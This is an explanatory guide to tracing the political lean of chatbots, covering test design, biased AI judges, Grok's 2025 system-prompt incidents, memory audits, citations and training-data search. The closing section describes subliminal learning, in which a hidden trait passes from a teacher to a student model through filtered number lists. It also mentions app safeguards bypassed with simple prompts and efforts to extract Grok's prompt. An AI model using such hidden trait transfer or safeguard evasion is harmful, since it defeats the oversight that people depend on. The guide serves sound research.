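Critics objected to the test's 30-word limit because few users impose one and an answer that short may not have room for both sides. When one critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without the limit, both gave fewer one-sided answers, and fewer still without the test's other style instructions. The objection weakens the claim that ChatGPT usually gives users one side. It does not explain why the missing side was so often the right-wing one, since a lack of space alone should cut either side about equally. Gemini also fit both sides into 30 words most of the time. The choice of questions could explain some of the imbalance if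 the test's right-wing answers were ones that few conservatives would give.

### What would count as neutral

The three tests are based on different ideas of neutrality, so a model can pass one and fail another. A model that writes equally forceful essays for open and closed borders does well on Anthropic's measure, even if it defends open borders whenever someone asks for its view. A model that mentions both sides and then always recommends the left-wing policy would count as balanced in the Post's test. Scoring in the middle of a questionnaire doesn't show that a model is neutral, because centrism is itself an ideology, as Ceron and colleagues point out.

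OpenAI's definition drew criticism soon after it appeared. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, called for a broader one. It had asked chatbots whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown, telling them to answer in one word and then explain, and it called its prompts entirely neutral. The wording favours neither party, but the instruction pushes the model to name one. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, thought the company's talk of objectivity was misleading about the subject of its paper. The goal in his headline is narrower than neutrality, since a chatbot could stop echoing its users and still lean the same way with all of them.

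Part of the dispute is about which questions are open. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several legitimate viewpoints, and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone has to judge when those conditions hold, and people who disagree about immigration often disagree about this too. If the evidence on immigration's effect on wages mostly supports one side, giving both sides equal space could itself be misleading.

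Investigators can avoid much of this by explaining a difference in what models say instead of a departure from neutrality. They can ask why a model defends immigration more often than it opposes it, or more often than an earlier checkpoint did, without deciding how often a neutral model would defend it.

### When the judge leans too

Open answers have to be labelled, and when there are thousands, another language model usually does it. Röttger and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels for 200 answers from two models, and the labels matched in 99 per cent of cases for one model and 100 per cent for the other. This was an easy task, because GPT-4 only had to decide whether a text agreed with a proposition, and the prompts had demanded a clear stance. Judging emphasis or strength of evidence is harder.

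A judge that mislabels neutral answers more often in one direction can make a model appear to lean that way. Ceron and colleagues tested the model that classified their training documents on 4,434 news articles with human labels. It labelled 14.1 per cent of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5 per cent right-leaning. A judge with the same error rates would label 141 of 1,000 neutral answers left-leaning and 55 right-leaning, a ratio of more than two to one.

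The judge may also accept a one-sided answer as balanced if it shares the political assumptions of the model under test. There is some evidence that models trained to score text have political leanings. Communications of the ACM reports that Suyash Fulay and colleagues gave three reward models more than 13,000 political statements, and that the models scored left-leaning statements higher. Reward models trained on factual datasets also scored left-leaning statements higher, although the team had removed the little political content they found in the data.

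A common safeguard is to use a second judge from another company. In Anthropic's test, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of the even-handedness judgements, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. High agreement shows that the judges apply the instructions in a similar way, but it can't rule out a shared bias, because both companies may have trained on much the same web text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the judges' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, whereas Claude marked such pairs down. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how the judge treats such answers.

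Human raters from opposing parties are a better check than a second model, because their biases should pull in opposite directions. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Agreement across parties is harder to attribute to the raters' own politics, although it shows only how people perceived the answers. An investigator can also test the judge by rewriting an answer to make an equally strong case for the other side and seeing whether the score changes.

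### When a trace is worth starting

Before starting a trace, an investigator should be able to state the result precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. For the immigration question, the statement might read: "On 1 October, this version of the model gave 2,000 open answers in English, at a temperature of 1 and with no system prompt. It defended immigration in 74 per cent of them, opposed it in 11 per cent and took no side in the rest. The share defending it stayed above 65 per cent under every paraphrase of the question. The model mostly answered yes when asked whether to keep immigration open and mostly no when asked whether to stop it. Raters from both main parties labelled a sample of the answers and largely agreed with the judge."

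The lean also has to be large compared with the variation that the test itself produces. If paraphrasing the prompts moves the figure by ten points, an experiment that uses different wordings before and after removing some training documents cannot detect a three-point effect. Using the same prompts both times helps, but telling 74 per cent from 71 per cent with reasonable confidence still takes several thousand independent answers from each model.

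A result that fails one of these checks may still need an explanation, but a different one. If the model defends immigration only when it has to pick an option, the cause is more likely to be in the examples that taught it to answer multiple-choice questions than in newspaper editorials. If it does so only when limited to 30 words, the explanation has to cover why it chooses that argument when it has room for just one. If the lean appears in German but not in English, searching English web pages is unlikely to reveal the cause.

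## Checking instructions, search results and user memory

A system prompt, a retrieved web page or a stored note about the user can produce a stance by itself, so it makes sense to check these before the trained model. A company can change an instruction overnight, and an outsider can often test one with a few hundred requests, whereas testing a group of training documents may mean training another model. An investigator who starts with the training data could spend months explaining a lean that came from one line in the system prompt.

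### Changing one layer at a time

The basic procedure is to keep the model fixed and change one layer around it at a time. Suppose a chatbot defends immigration in 74 per cent of its answers. The investigator collects 200 answers in the ordinary set-up and 200 more with web search off and everything else the same, then repeats the comparison for each of the other layers. One of these is the access route. Most people use an app, but developers send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API).

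| What to vary | Comparison | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | With and without the suspected line | How much the remaining instructions matter |
| Web search | On and off | The share of questions that the model refuses |
| Memory | On and off in the same account | The instructions about using memory |
| Access route | App and API | Prompt, tools, safeguards and perhaps the model |

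Switching instructions, search or memory on or off seldom changes only one thing. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese repost of the chatbot Grok's prompts, shows a conditional template. If memory is on, the software adds several sentences about earlier conversations and how users can delete them. Turning Grok's memory off therefore removes instructions as well as memories.

Changing one layer at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of layers. An instruction to distrust the media, for example, may have no effect until a search brings in news articles. Four layers with two settings each give 16 combinations, so collecting 200 answers for each combination means 3,200 answers. That still takes little compute compared with training a model.

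Repeated answers under identical conditions show how much variation to expect by chance. If the true rate is 74 per cent in both conditions, two sets of 200 answers will still differ by four percentage points or more about a third of the time. When one line of the prompt looks responsible, the investigator should remove it from the full prompt to see whether the behaviour depends on it, then add it to a bare prompt to see whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

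### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok on the social network X, where users can tag it in a post to ask a question. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reported by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

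That explanation fits the way the claims appeared, suddenly and in replies on any subject, whereas a lean learned in training would more likely show up on related questions. But outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of what the line said and who had added it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that xAI had already blamed an employee in February, after users discovered an instruction that briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

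After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised that the public could review every change. This let outsiders see some of what happened in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another new line read "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, guessed at the time that these two lines had caused the problem.

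xAI's own account, published on 12 July, blamed different lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as tracing the behaviour to a code update late on 7 July, which brought back a set of deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and had identified three lines. One included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others called for replies that reflected the tone of the post and for replying "just like a human". According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

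Willison found that the prompts xAI blamed were missing from its published history on GitHub, so anyone studying that page had seen an incomplete prompt. The timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because xAI removed the published line on the same day it took the bot offline. An outsider could now add the three lines to an API request, but that would only test whether they can produce such posts, not whether they did on 8 July. xAI's account is plausible because it had the deployed system and describes the right kind of experiment, but it also had an interest in finding a cause it could fix quickly.

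Even if the three lines made the difference, they don't explain the whole episode. Willison quotes a reader, Ian Bicking, who objected that a prompt tweak could not push other models into racism and Nazism. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University pointed to the unfiltered online data used in early training. An investigator could test this by giving the same lines and posts to several models. If only Grok praised Hitler, its training would help explain why the instructions had that effect.

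The episode also affected later answers through web search. xAI reported on 15 July that Grok 4, its newest model, had searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. The company added an instruction not to rely on outside sources for questions about Grok's identity. Because the model had also been searching for its owner's views, xAI added another line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

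The New York Times used the published prompts to measure their political effect. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters sent Grok 41 political questions through the API under system prompts from different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt.

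By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). So an investigator can't assume that an instruction moves every answer in the direction its wording suggests.

Replaying old prompts on one model is better than comparing old posts, because xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and posts from before and after that date may come from different models. This method cannot cover unpublished instructions. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that did not have xAI's editorial instructions, and that version gave much more neutral answers.

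### The same question with and without memory

Memory differs from user to user, so testing it in users' own accounts is the most realistic approach. CITP Blog, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes such an audit. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their accounts. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

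The participants had told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers gave the judges all four answers to a question together, in random order, without saying which had used memory. If a judge rated every answer slightly too far left, the error would largely cancel out when the researchers compared the ratings.

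The comparison needs a second answer in each setting because ChatGPT seldom writes the same answer twice. An answer with memory and an answer without it would differ even if memory had no effect. Suppose that every answer in every setting has an equal chance of scoring 0 or 1. Any two answers will then differ by half a point on average, and a study with one answer per setting could mistake this difference for personalization. Comparing two non-personalized answers shows how much answers differ when the setting stays the same.

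In the audit, answers often differed even when the memory setting stayed the same. On questions about local election news, 38 per cent of pairs with one answer from each setting differed by at least one point on the judges' scale, compared with 24 per cent of pairs from the same setting. Across all questions, changing the memory setting increased the average difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point.

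That result shows that memory changes the slant, but not in which direction. The researchers also measured direction and found that personalized answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's side 19 per cent of the time and at least a point further away 14 per cent of the time. The average shift was 0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, and the Republican shift alone could be due to chance.

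In one check that did not depend on the AI judges, turning memory on for Democratic users reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56 to 48 per cent. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the political lean of the cited sites, so most of the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasize.

The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method and data. The audit also measures only the effect of memory. With memory off, a model can often still receive the user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the "non-personalized" answers may be partly personalized.

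CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 167 users about a week after the election. The effect of memory on slant was similar, at 0.16 standard deviations. The shift toward the user's party was 0.08, and chance would produce a shift that large about 7 per cent of the time if memory had no such effect. The evidence that memory changes answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shifts them toward the user's party.

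ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice changed much more. Before the election, 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate. Afterwards, 34 of 616 named a better match, mostly Democrats. Half of the 34 came with memory on and half with memory off, so memory doesn't explain the increase. The researchers had also changed the question from "Who should I vote for" to "Who should I have voted for", so they cannot tell whether the end of the election or the past tense made the difference. Asking both questions before and after the election would have separated the two effects.

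### What citations can show

Many chatbots list the web pages behind an answer, so search looks easier to check than memory. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8 per cent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 per cent.

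Those percentages represent 17 and 7 answers out of 24, so the ranking of the chatbots is less certain than the decimal places make it look. The prompts were about selected sites, so the overall figure does not estimate how often chatbots cite those sites when answering ordinary election questions. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

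Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so even a search tool with no political lean could have returned more of their pages. Comparing the chatbots with ordinary search engines would help to test this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison for state-controlled and state-aligned media, and found that AI answers largely cited such sites at rates similar to search engine links.

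A citation shows that the system retrieved a page and linked to it. The system may have chosen that page because of the search terms, the search engine's ranking, the number of pages the site publishes or an agreement with the publisher. ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose voting information OpenAI had integrated into the service, in 78 per cent of its answers to the Princeton team's requests for voting advice before the midterms, and in none a week after the vote.

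A citation does not establish that the cited page influenced the model's stance. The model might have taken the same position without the page and added the link as support. An investigator can test this by supplying the retrieved pages by hand through the API, replacing one with a page that argues the opposite, and counting how often the stance changes.

Researchers can also compare versions of a model with access to different sources. Miyazaki and Hall studied party recommendations in a Japanese election by collecting 36,300 responses from five models, using invented voter profiles. Giving the system access to posts on X increased left-leaning recommendations, which Stanford APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre, calls the opposite of what American discussion of X would suggest. A researcher who counted citations to X and assumed they moved the answers to the right would have got the direction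 wrong.

### When the app and the API disagree

In October 2026, a study by the research and design studio Convovo drew attention for the partisan split in two models' voting advice. Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who leads the studio, asked the models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races. The prompt continued: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

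The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same direct question. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect people's experience of using ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' safeguards and that the resulting choices largely matched the API results. The Princeton audit supports OpenAI's objection for ordinary use before the election, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright. Parikh's test is still useful for finding a lean that the app's safeguards might conceal. Comparing the app with the API does not show which safeguard is responsible, because the two can differ in instructions, tools and settings at once.

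Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search turned off, supplying the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in the other five races. Democrats received 96 per cent of its choices, almost the same as with search. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already "in the weights", meaning its parameters.

Without search, Grok refused to choose in 27 of the 30 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh attributed its Republican choices to the search terms and sources. The test shows that Grok's Republican lean depended on having search available, but three choices are weak evidence of which party it would otherwise favour.

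Even if search results explain a model's political lean, its choice of searches still needs explaining. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more often for healthcare and abortion. The model generates these search terms, so they may reflect its training or an instruction in its prompt. Swapping the retrieved pages between the two models would show how much their choices depend on the pages. If GPT still chose Democrats after receiving Grok's pages, the sources alone could not account for the difference between the models.

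### What an outsider cannot see

Every API request to Grok in the Convovo study included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could not see or remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. That is roughly 900 words of English, enough for detailed instructions on what to search for. A request may therefore contain instructions even when the developer sends no system prompt.

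Asking a chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable way to learn its instructions. In July 2025, Willison relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, refused to reveal its instructions. He later added that this might have been a display fault. Another user had obtained what looked like the prompt, but Willison warned that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search, and he concluded that nobody outside the company could tell.

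A service may also route requests to different models, depending on the difficulty of the request or the user's subscription. If turning on memory makes a request longer and this sends it to another model, an investigator may think memory changed the answer when the switch in models did. Users generally can't rule this out unless the service reports which model wrote each answer.

Companies can also update a model or its instructions without announcing it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different outputs, and lists subscription tier, location and language among other reasons outputs vary. Asking the same questions at regular intervals helps to date a change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked models' answers through an election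 season and released the data, so later researchers can check for shifts that nobody was looking for at the time.

Investigators can alternate between the settings instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that if the company changes something halfway through, the change affects both about equally. They should also save each full answer with its date, account settings and cited pages, because the service may have changed by the time someone questions the result.

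Parikh could not write the entire prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol or keep a fixed copy of the model, as he could have with an open-weight model. Training is the most likely source of the Democratic choices that the model still made without search, but his test cannot rule out a hidden instruction from OpenAI.

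## Searching the training data for political content

If a chatbot still defends immigration with its system prompt, web search and memory switched off, the cause probably lies in its training, and the training text is the obvious place to look first. Anyone can download that text if the developer publishes it, but there may be too much to read. Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, takes up about four terabytes. Investigators can label a sample and generalise from it, or search the whole corpus for particular words.

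### Labelling a sample

Ceron and colleagues sampled the training corpora of three models that share little data: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. An earlier version of the study covered OLMo 2 instead of Olmo 3 and used a different classifier.

The team drew its samples with reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through a corpus. For Dolma 3, the program keeps the first 500,000 documents. Each later document then has a 500,000/i chance of replacing a randomly chosen one in the sample, where i is the number of documents read so far. Every document therefore has the same chance of ending up in the final sample. The team left out the code and mathematics sections of each corpus, then dropped documents not in English. A classifier labelled the rest as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

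| Corpus | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning set | Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference set | Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
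| Dolma (pretraining) | OLMo 2 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning set | OLMo 2 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, though both are rare. The samples are so large that sampling error hardly matters. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio is 1.73 to 1.82. Counting documents instead of tokens could matter more. Models train on tokens, so a 10,000-word report has far more influence on the parameters than a two-line comment, but the percentages count each as one document.

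Left- and right-leaning documents mostly cover the same topics. The team grouped a sample of them into 60 topics, and in Dolma 3 the left and the right shared 16 of their 20 most frequent ones. The other four were gay rights, gender roles, racism, and equity in housing and energy on the left, and net neutrality, free markets, Senate tax votes, and Christian faith on the right.

Two of the frequent topic clusters in the fine-tuning set look like chatbot answers that decline to write something offensive. Their typical words include "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "inclusive", and one also has "assistant" and "request". If the classifier tends to label such answers left-leaning, part of the six-to-one ratio comes from examples that teach caution and contain few arguments about policy.

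### How far to trust the labels

The earlier classifier, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, found 66 per cent of the left-leaning articles and the same share of the right-leaning ones in a set of news articles labelled by humans. Missing a third of each side would not change the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. False positives are a bigger concern, because almost all of the corpus is neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled 2 per cent of OLMo 2's neutral documents left-leaning, those errors would make up nearly half of the documents it labelled left-leaning.

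The classifier wrongly labelled about 14 per cent of the neutral news articles described earlier as left or right. Its error rate on web text must be lower, since it labelled only 4.2 per cent of Dolma left-leaning. When the team later grouped a sample of neutral documents by topic, the three largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, which are hard to mistake for politics. But nobody measured the error rate on such text. On the neutral articles, the classifier wrongly chose "left" 2.6 times as often as "right", close to the 2.8 ratio of left to right labels it gave Dolma. A corpus with no imbalance could therefore give a similar ratio if enough of the labels were mistakes.

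The current version uses two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. A document counts as left- or right-leaning if at least one model labels it that way, and Gemma's label is used if one model labels it left and the other right. The pair found 59 per cent of the left-leaning news articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. Missing a larger share of the left-leaning articles would make the imbalance look smaller than it is. The pair did better on 145 documents from Dolma, finding 81 per cent of the left-leaning and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones, but that test included no neutral documents, so it couldn't measure false positives. Dolma's ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.8 between the two versions, but the team changed both the classifier and the corpus, so the fall can't be attributed to either change.

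Counting sources avoids using the classifier. In the earlier version, Ceron and colleagues matched the web addresses of sampled documents against a list of popular American news outlets with known leanings. The Dolma sample had 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, a left-leaning share of 84 per cent. Because most outlets on the list lean left, the team gave each right-leaning document more weight, which lowered the share to 59.3 per cent. The share was 62 per cent for RefinedWeb and 65.3 per cent for OLMo 2's midtraining data.

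This is the best evidence that the imbalance is not just an artefact of the classifier. It is limited, because the matched documents make up only about 1 per cent of the Dolma sample, and left-leaning newspapers also publish non-political material such as football results. The weighted figure shows whether the corpus favours left-leaning outlets more than the list itself does. The unweighted figure of 84 per cent is the relevant one for what the model trained on, because training applies no such correction.

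### Do models match their corpora?

The team then compared the political stances in the documents with those of the models. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the documents' stances on eight policies, and the corpus score for each policy is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the OLMo 2 sample, 413 documents supported restrictive migration and 588 opposed it, for a score of −0.17. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning set, the counts were 17 and 87, for a score of −0.67. The migration labels are fairly reliable. In a test, 86 per cent of the migration stances that GPT-5.4 mini assigned were correct, compared with 69 per cent for law and order.

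The models' own scores on the same policies came from the 239-statement questionnaire. Across pairs of models and corpora, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87 in the earlier version and 0.88 in the current one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion.

These correlations do not prove that models repeat the politics of their data, because each is based on only eight points, one per policy. A correlation of 0.88 from eight points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's correlation, 0.63 in the earlier version, was not statistically significant.

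The way the policies are coded also raises the correlation. Under the team's scheme, the left supports four of the eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state, and opposes the other four, such as restrictive migration. Any left-leaning corpus and any left-leaning model will therefore score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. If they had nothing else in common, and the strength of each score were a random number between 0 and 1, the correlation would still be about 0.75. A shared lean could therefore account for most of the reported 0.88.

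The corpora are also too similar for the comparison to single one out. In the current version, their scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and in the earlier version, Dolma and RefinedWeb correlated at 0.99. OLMo 2's base model correlated with Dolma at 0.88. Given the 0.99 and 0.88 correlations, its correlation with RefinedWeb, which is not in its training mix, must lie between 0.80 and 0.94. Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, correlated with it at 0.82. A model may therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on as well as another model matches its own training corpus.

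In the earlier version, the pretraining corpora and the models disagreed on only one policy. The corpora leaned against an open foreign policy, while the models supported it. Ceron and colleagues suggested that this was because the questionnaire's statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about Guantánamo, Ukraine and American trade. The mismatch disappeared in the current version, after the team replaced the stance classifier. Even in RefinedWeb and The Pile, which had not changed, supporting documents now outnumber opposing ones by 475 to 307 and by 792 to 559. Labelling errors are therefore a more likely cause of the mismatch than the difference in subject matter. An investigator looking for a training stage that reversed the models' view of foreign policy would probably have been trying to explain a reversal that never happened.

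Ceron and colleagues found that the training text already leaned left, and that most of the base models showed the same lean before any human raters were involved. This counts against the popular account that a company's raters introduce a left-wing lean into a model trained on balanced text. Ceron and colleagues state, however, that the correlation does not establish a cause. A stronger test would take models trained on corpora that differ in their stance on a policy and check whether the models' answers differ in the same direction. This is difficult while English web corpora are so alike.

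### Searching for exact words

Sampling the training data is a poor way to find a particular sentence. If an argument appears in one document in ten million, a sample of 500,000 documents will probably miss it. Search engines built for training data can search the full dataset instead.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine that searches text using a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by what follows. Take the seven-word corpus "we need workers and we need homes" and number the words from 0 to 6. Sorting the positions alphabetically by the text that starts there gives 3 (and…), 6 (homes), 5 (need homes), 1 (need workers…), 4 (we need homes), 0 (we need workers…), 2 (workers…). The two occurrences of "we need", at positions 4 and 0, are now next to each other. All occurrences of a phrase form a block like this, so the engine only has to find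 where the block begins and ends. It finds each end by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain that end, and repeating. Doubling the corpus adds one step to this search, and a trillion tokens take about 40 steps. The index needs 7 bytes of disk space per token. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

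An investigator could use a search tool to compare how often "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" occur in a training corpus. These counts measure vocabulary rather than stance, because an article attacking the phrase "illegal immigrants" also contains it. It is safer to collect documents with the search and then label them. Ceron and colleagues describe a study by Xu and others that took roughly this approach, using a related tool to collect documents on 32 US Supreme Court cases, some about abortion and voting rights.

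Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start from a model's answer instead of a phrase. Their tool compares the answer with the model's full training data, which for OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter version means 3.2 billion documents, post-training examples included. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the data, does not run past the end of a sentence, and does not lie inside a longer match.
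2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much distinctive vocabulary they share with the question and the answer together.

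The whole process takes about four and a half seconds. In an early test, a human expert rated the relevance of the top document for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90.

A document can be relevant to a model's answer without having caused it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. Short matches are common even when nothing has been copied. In the infini-gram study, the researchers took human-written documents and removed close copies of them from The Pile. At a typical point in one of these documents, the six preceding tokens still occurred in the same order somewhere in the corpus, though the writers had not taken them from there. A model's answer about immigration will also match thousands of pages, because people keep using the same phrases.

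The second step is a particular problem for political text. "Immigration is good for the economy" states a position in common words, so the tool is likely to drop it and keep the name of an obscure think tank instead. The documents the tool shows may also quote a sentence to attack it.

Exact search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name breaks a long match into shorter ones that many documents share. Much the same problem arises when a model restates an editorial's argument in new words.

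The search tool is good at finding training examples that might have caused a reply. If an unusual sentence in the reply appears in a single fine-tuning example, the investigator can test whether that example mattered by retraining the model without it or by estimating its effect with methods such as influence functions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption behind both labelling and searching, that text which changes a model's politics will look political. They called the effect subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal, such as wolves. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer containing something other than numbers.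 A "student" model trains on 10,000 of these answers without seeing the teacher's prompt. The researchers then ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one set-up, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. No one could have predicted this by reading the training data, and a search for "wolf" would have returned no results.

The effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt used in the student's training, the wolf share fell to 12.9 per cent. They had trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters instead, hence their paper's title. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did produce the effect while training all the parameters, though on a very small model, so Nief and colleagues' title is too strong.

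Transfer depends largely on whether the teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. Their theoretical explanation is that when two models start from the same parameters, training one on any kind of output from the other tends to move it toward the other. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo on numbers generated by Qwen, and Qwen on numbers generated by OLMo, testing preferences for three animals in each direction. The students' preferences for those animals stayed close to their starting rates or fell.

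Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base between teacher and student helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. They compared each student with control students whose training numbers came from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students beat every control, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, 19 per cent did, typically by 0.8 points, although one gained 61 points.

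They also found part of the signal in how often certain numbers occur. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, small Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36 per cent. To recognise this trace in the data, an investigator would have to know already which numbers go with which animal.

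Ordinary prose can also pass a preference to a model trained on it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training a model on faithful paraphrases of other texts raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 when they contradicted the preference. Even selecting examples may be enough to transfer a bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a technique that does so by choosing pairs from an existing preference dataset, without generating any text.

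All these results concern animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with a teacher model that loves owls cannot show whether the student acquires that love or only a tendency to mention owls. This difference matters for politics because a model can keep bringing up immigration without taking a side on it.

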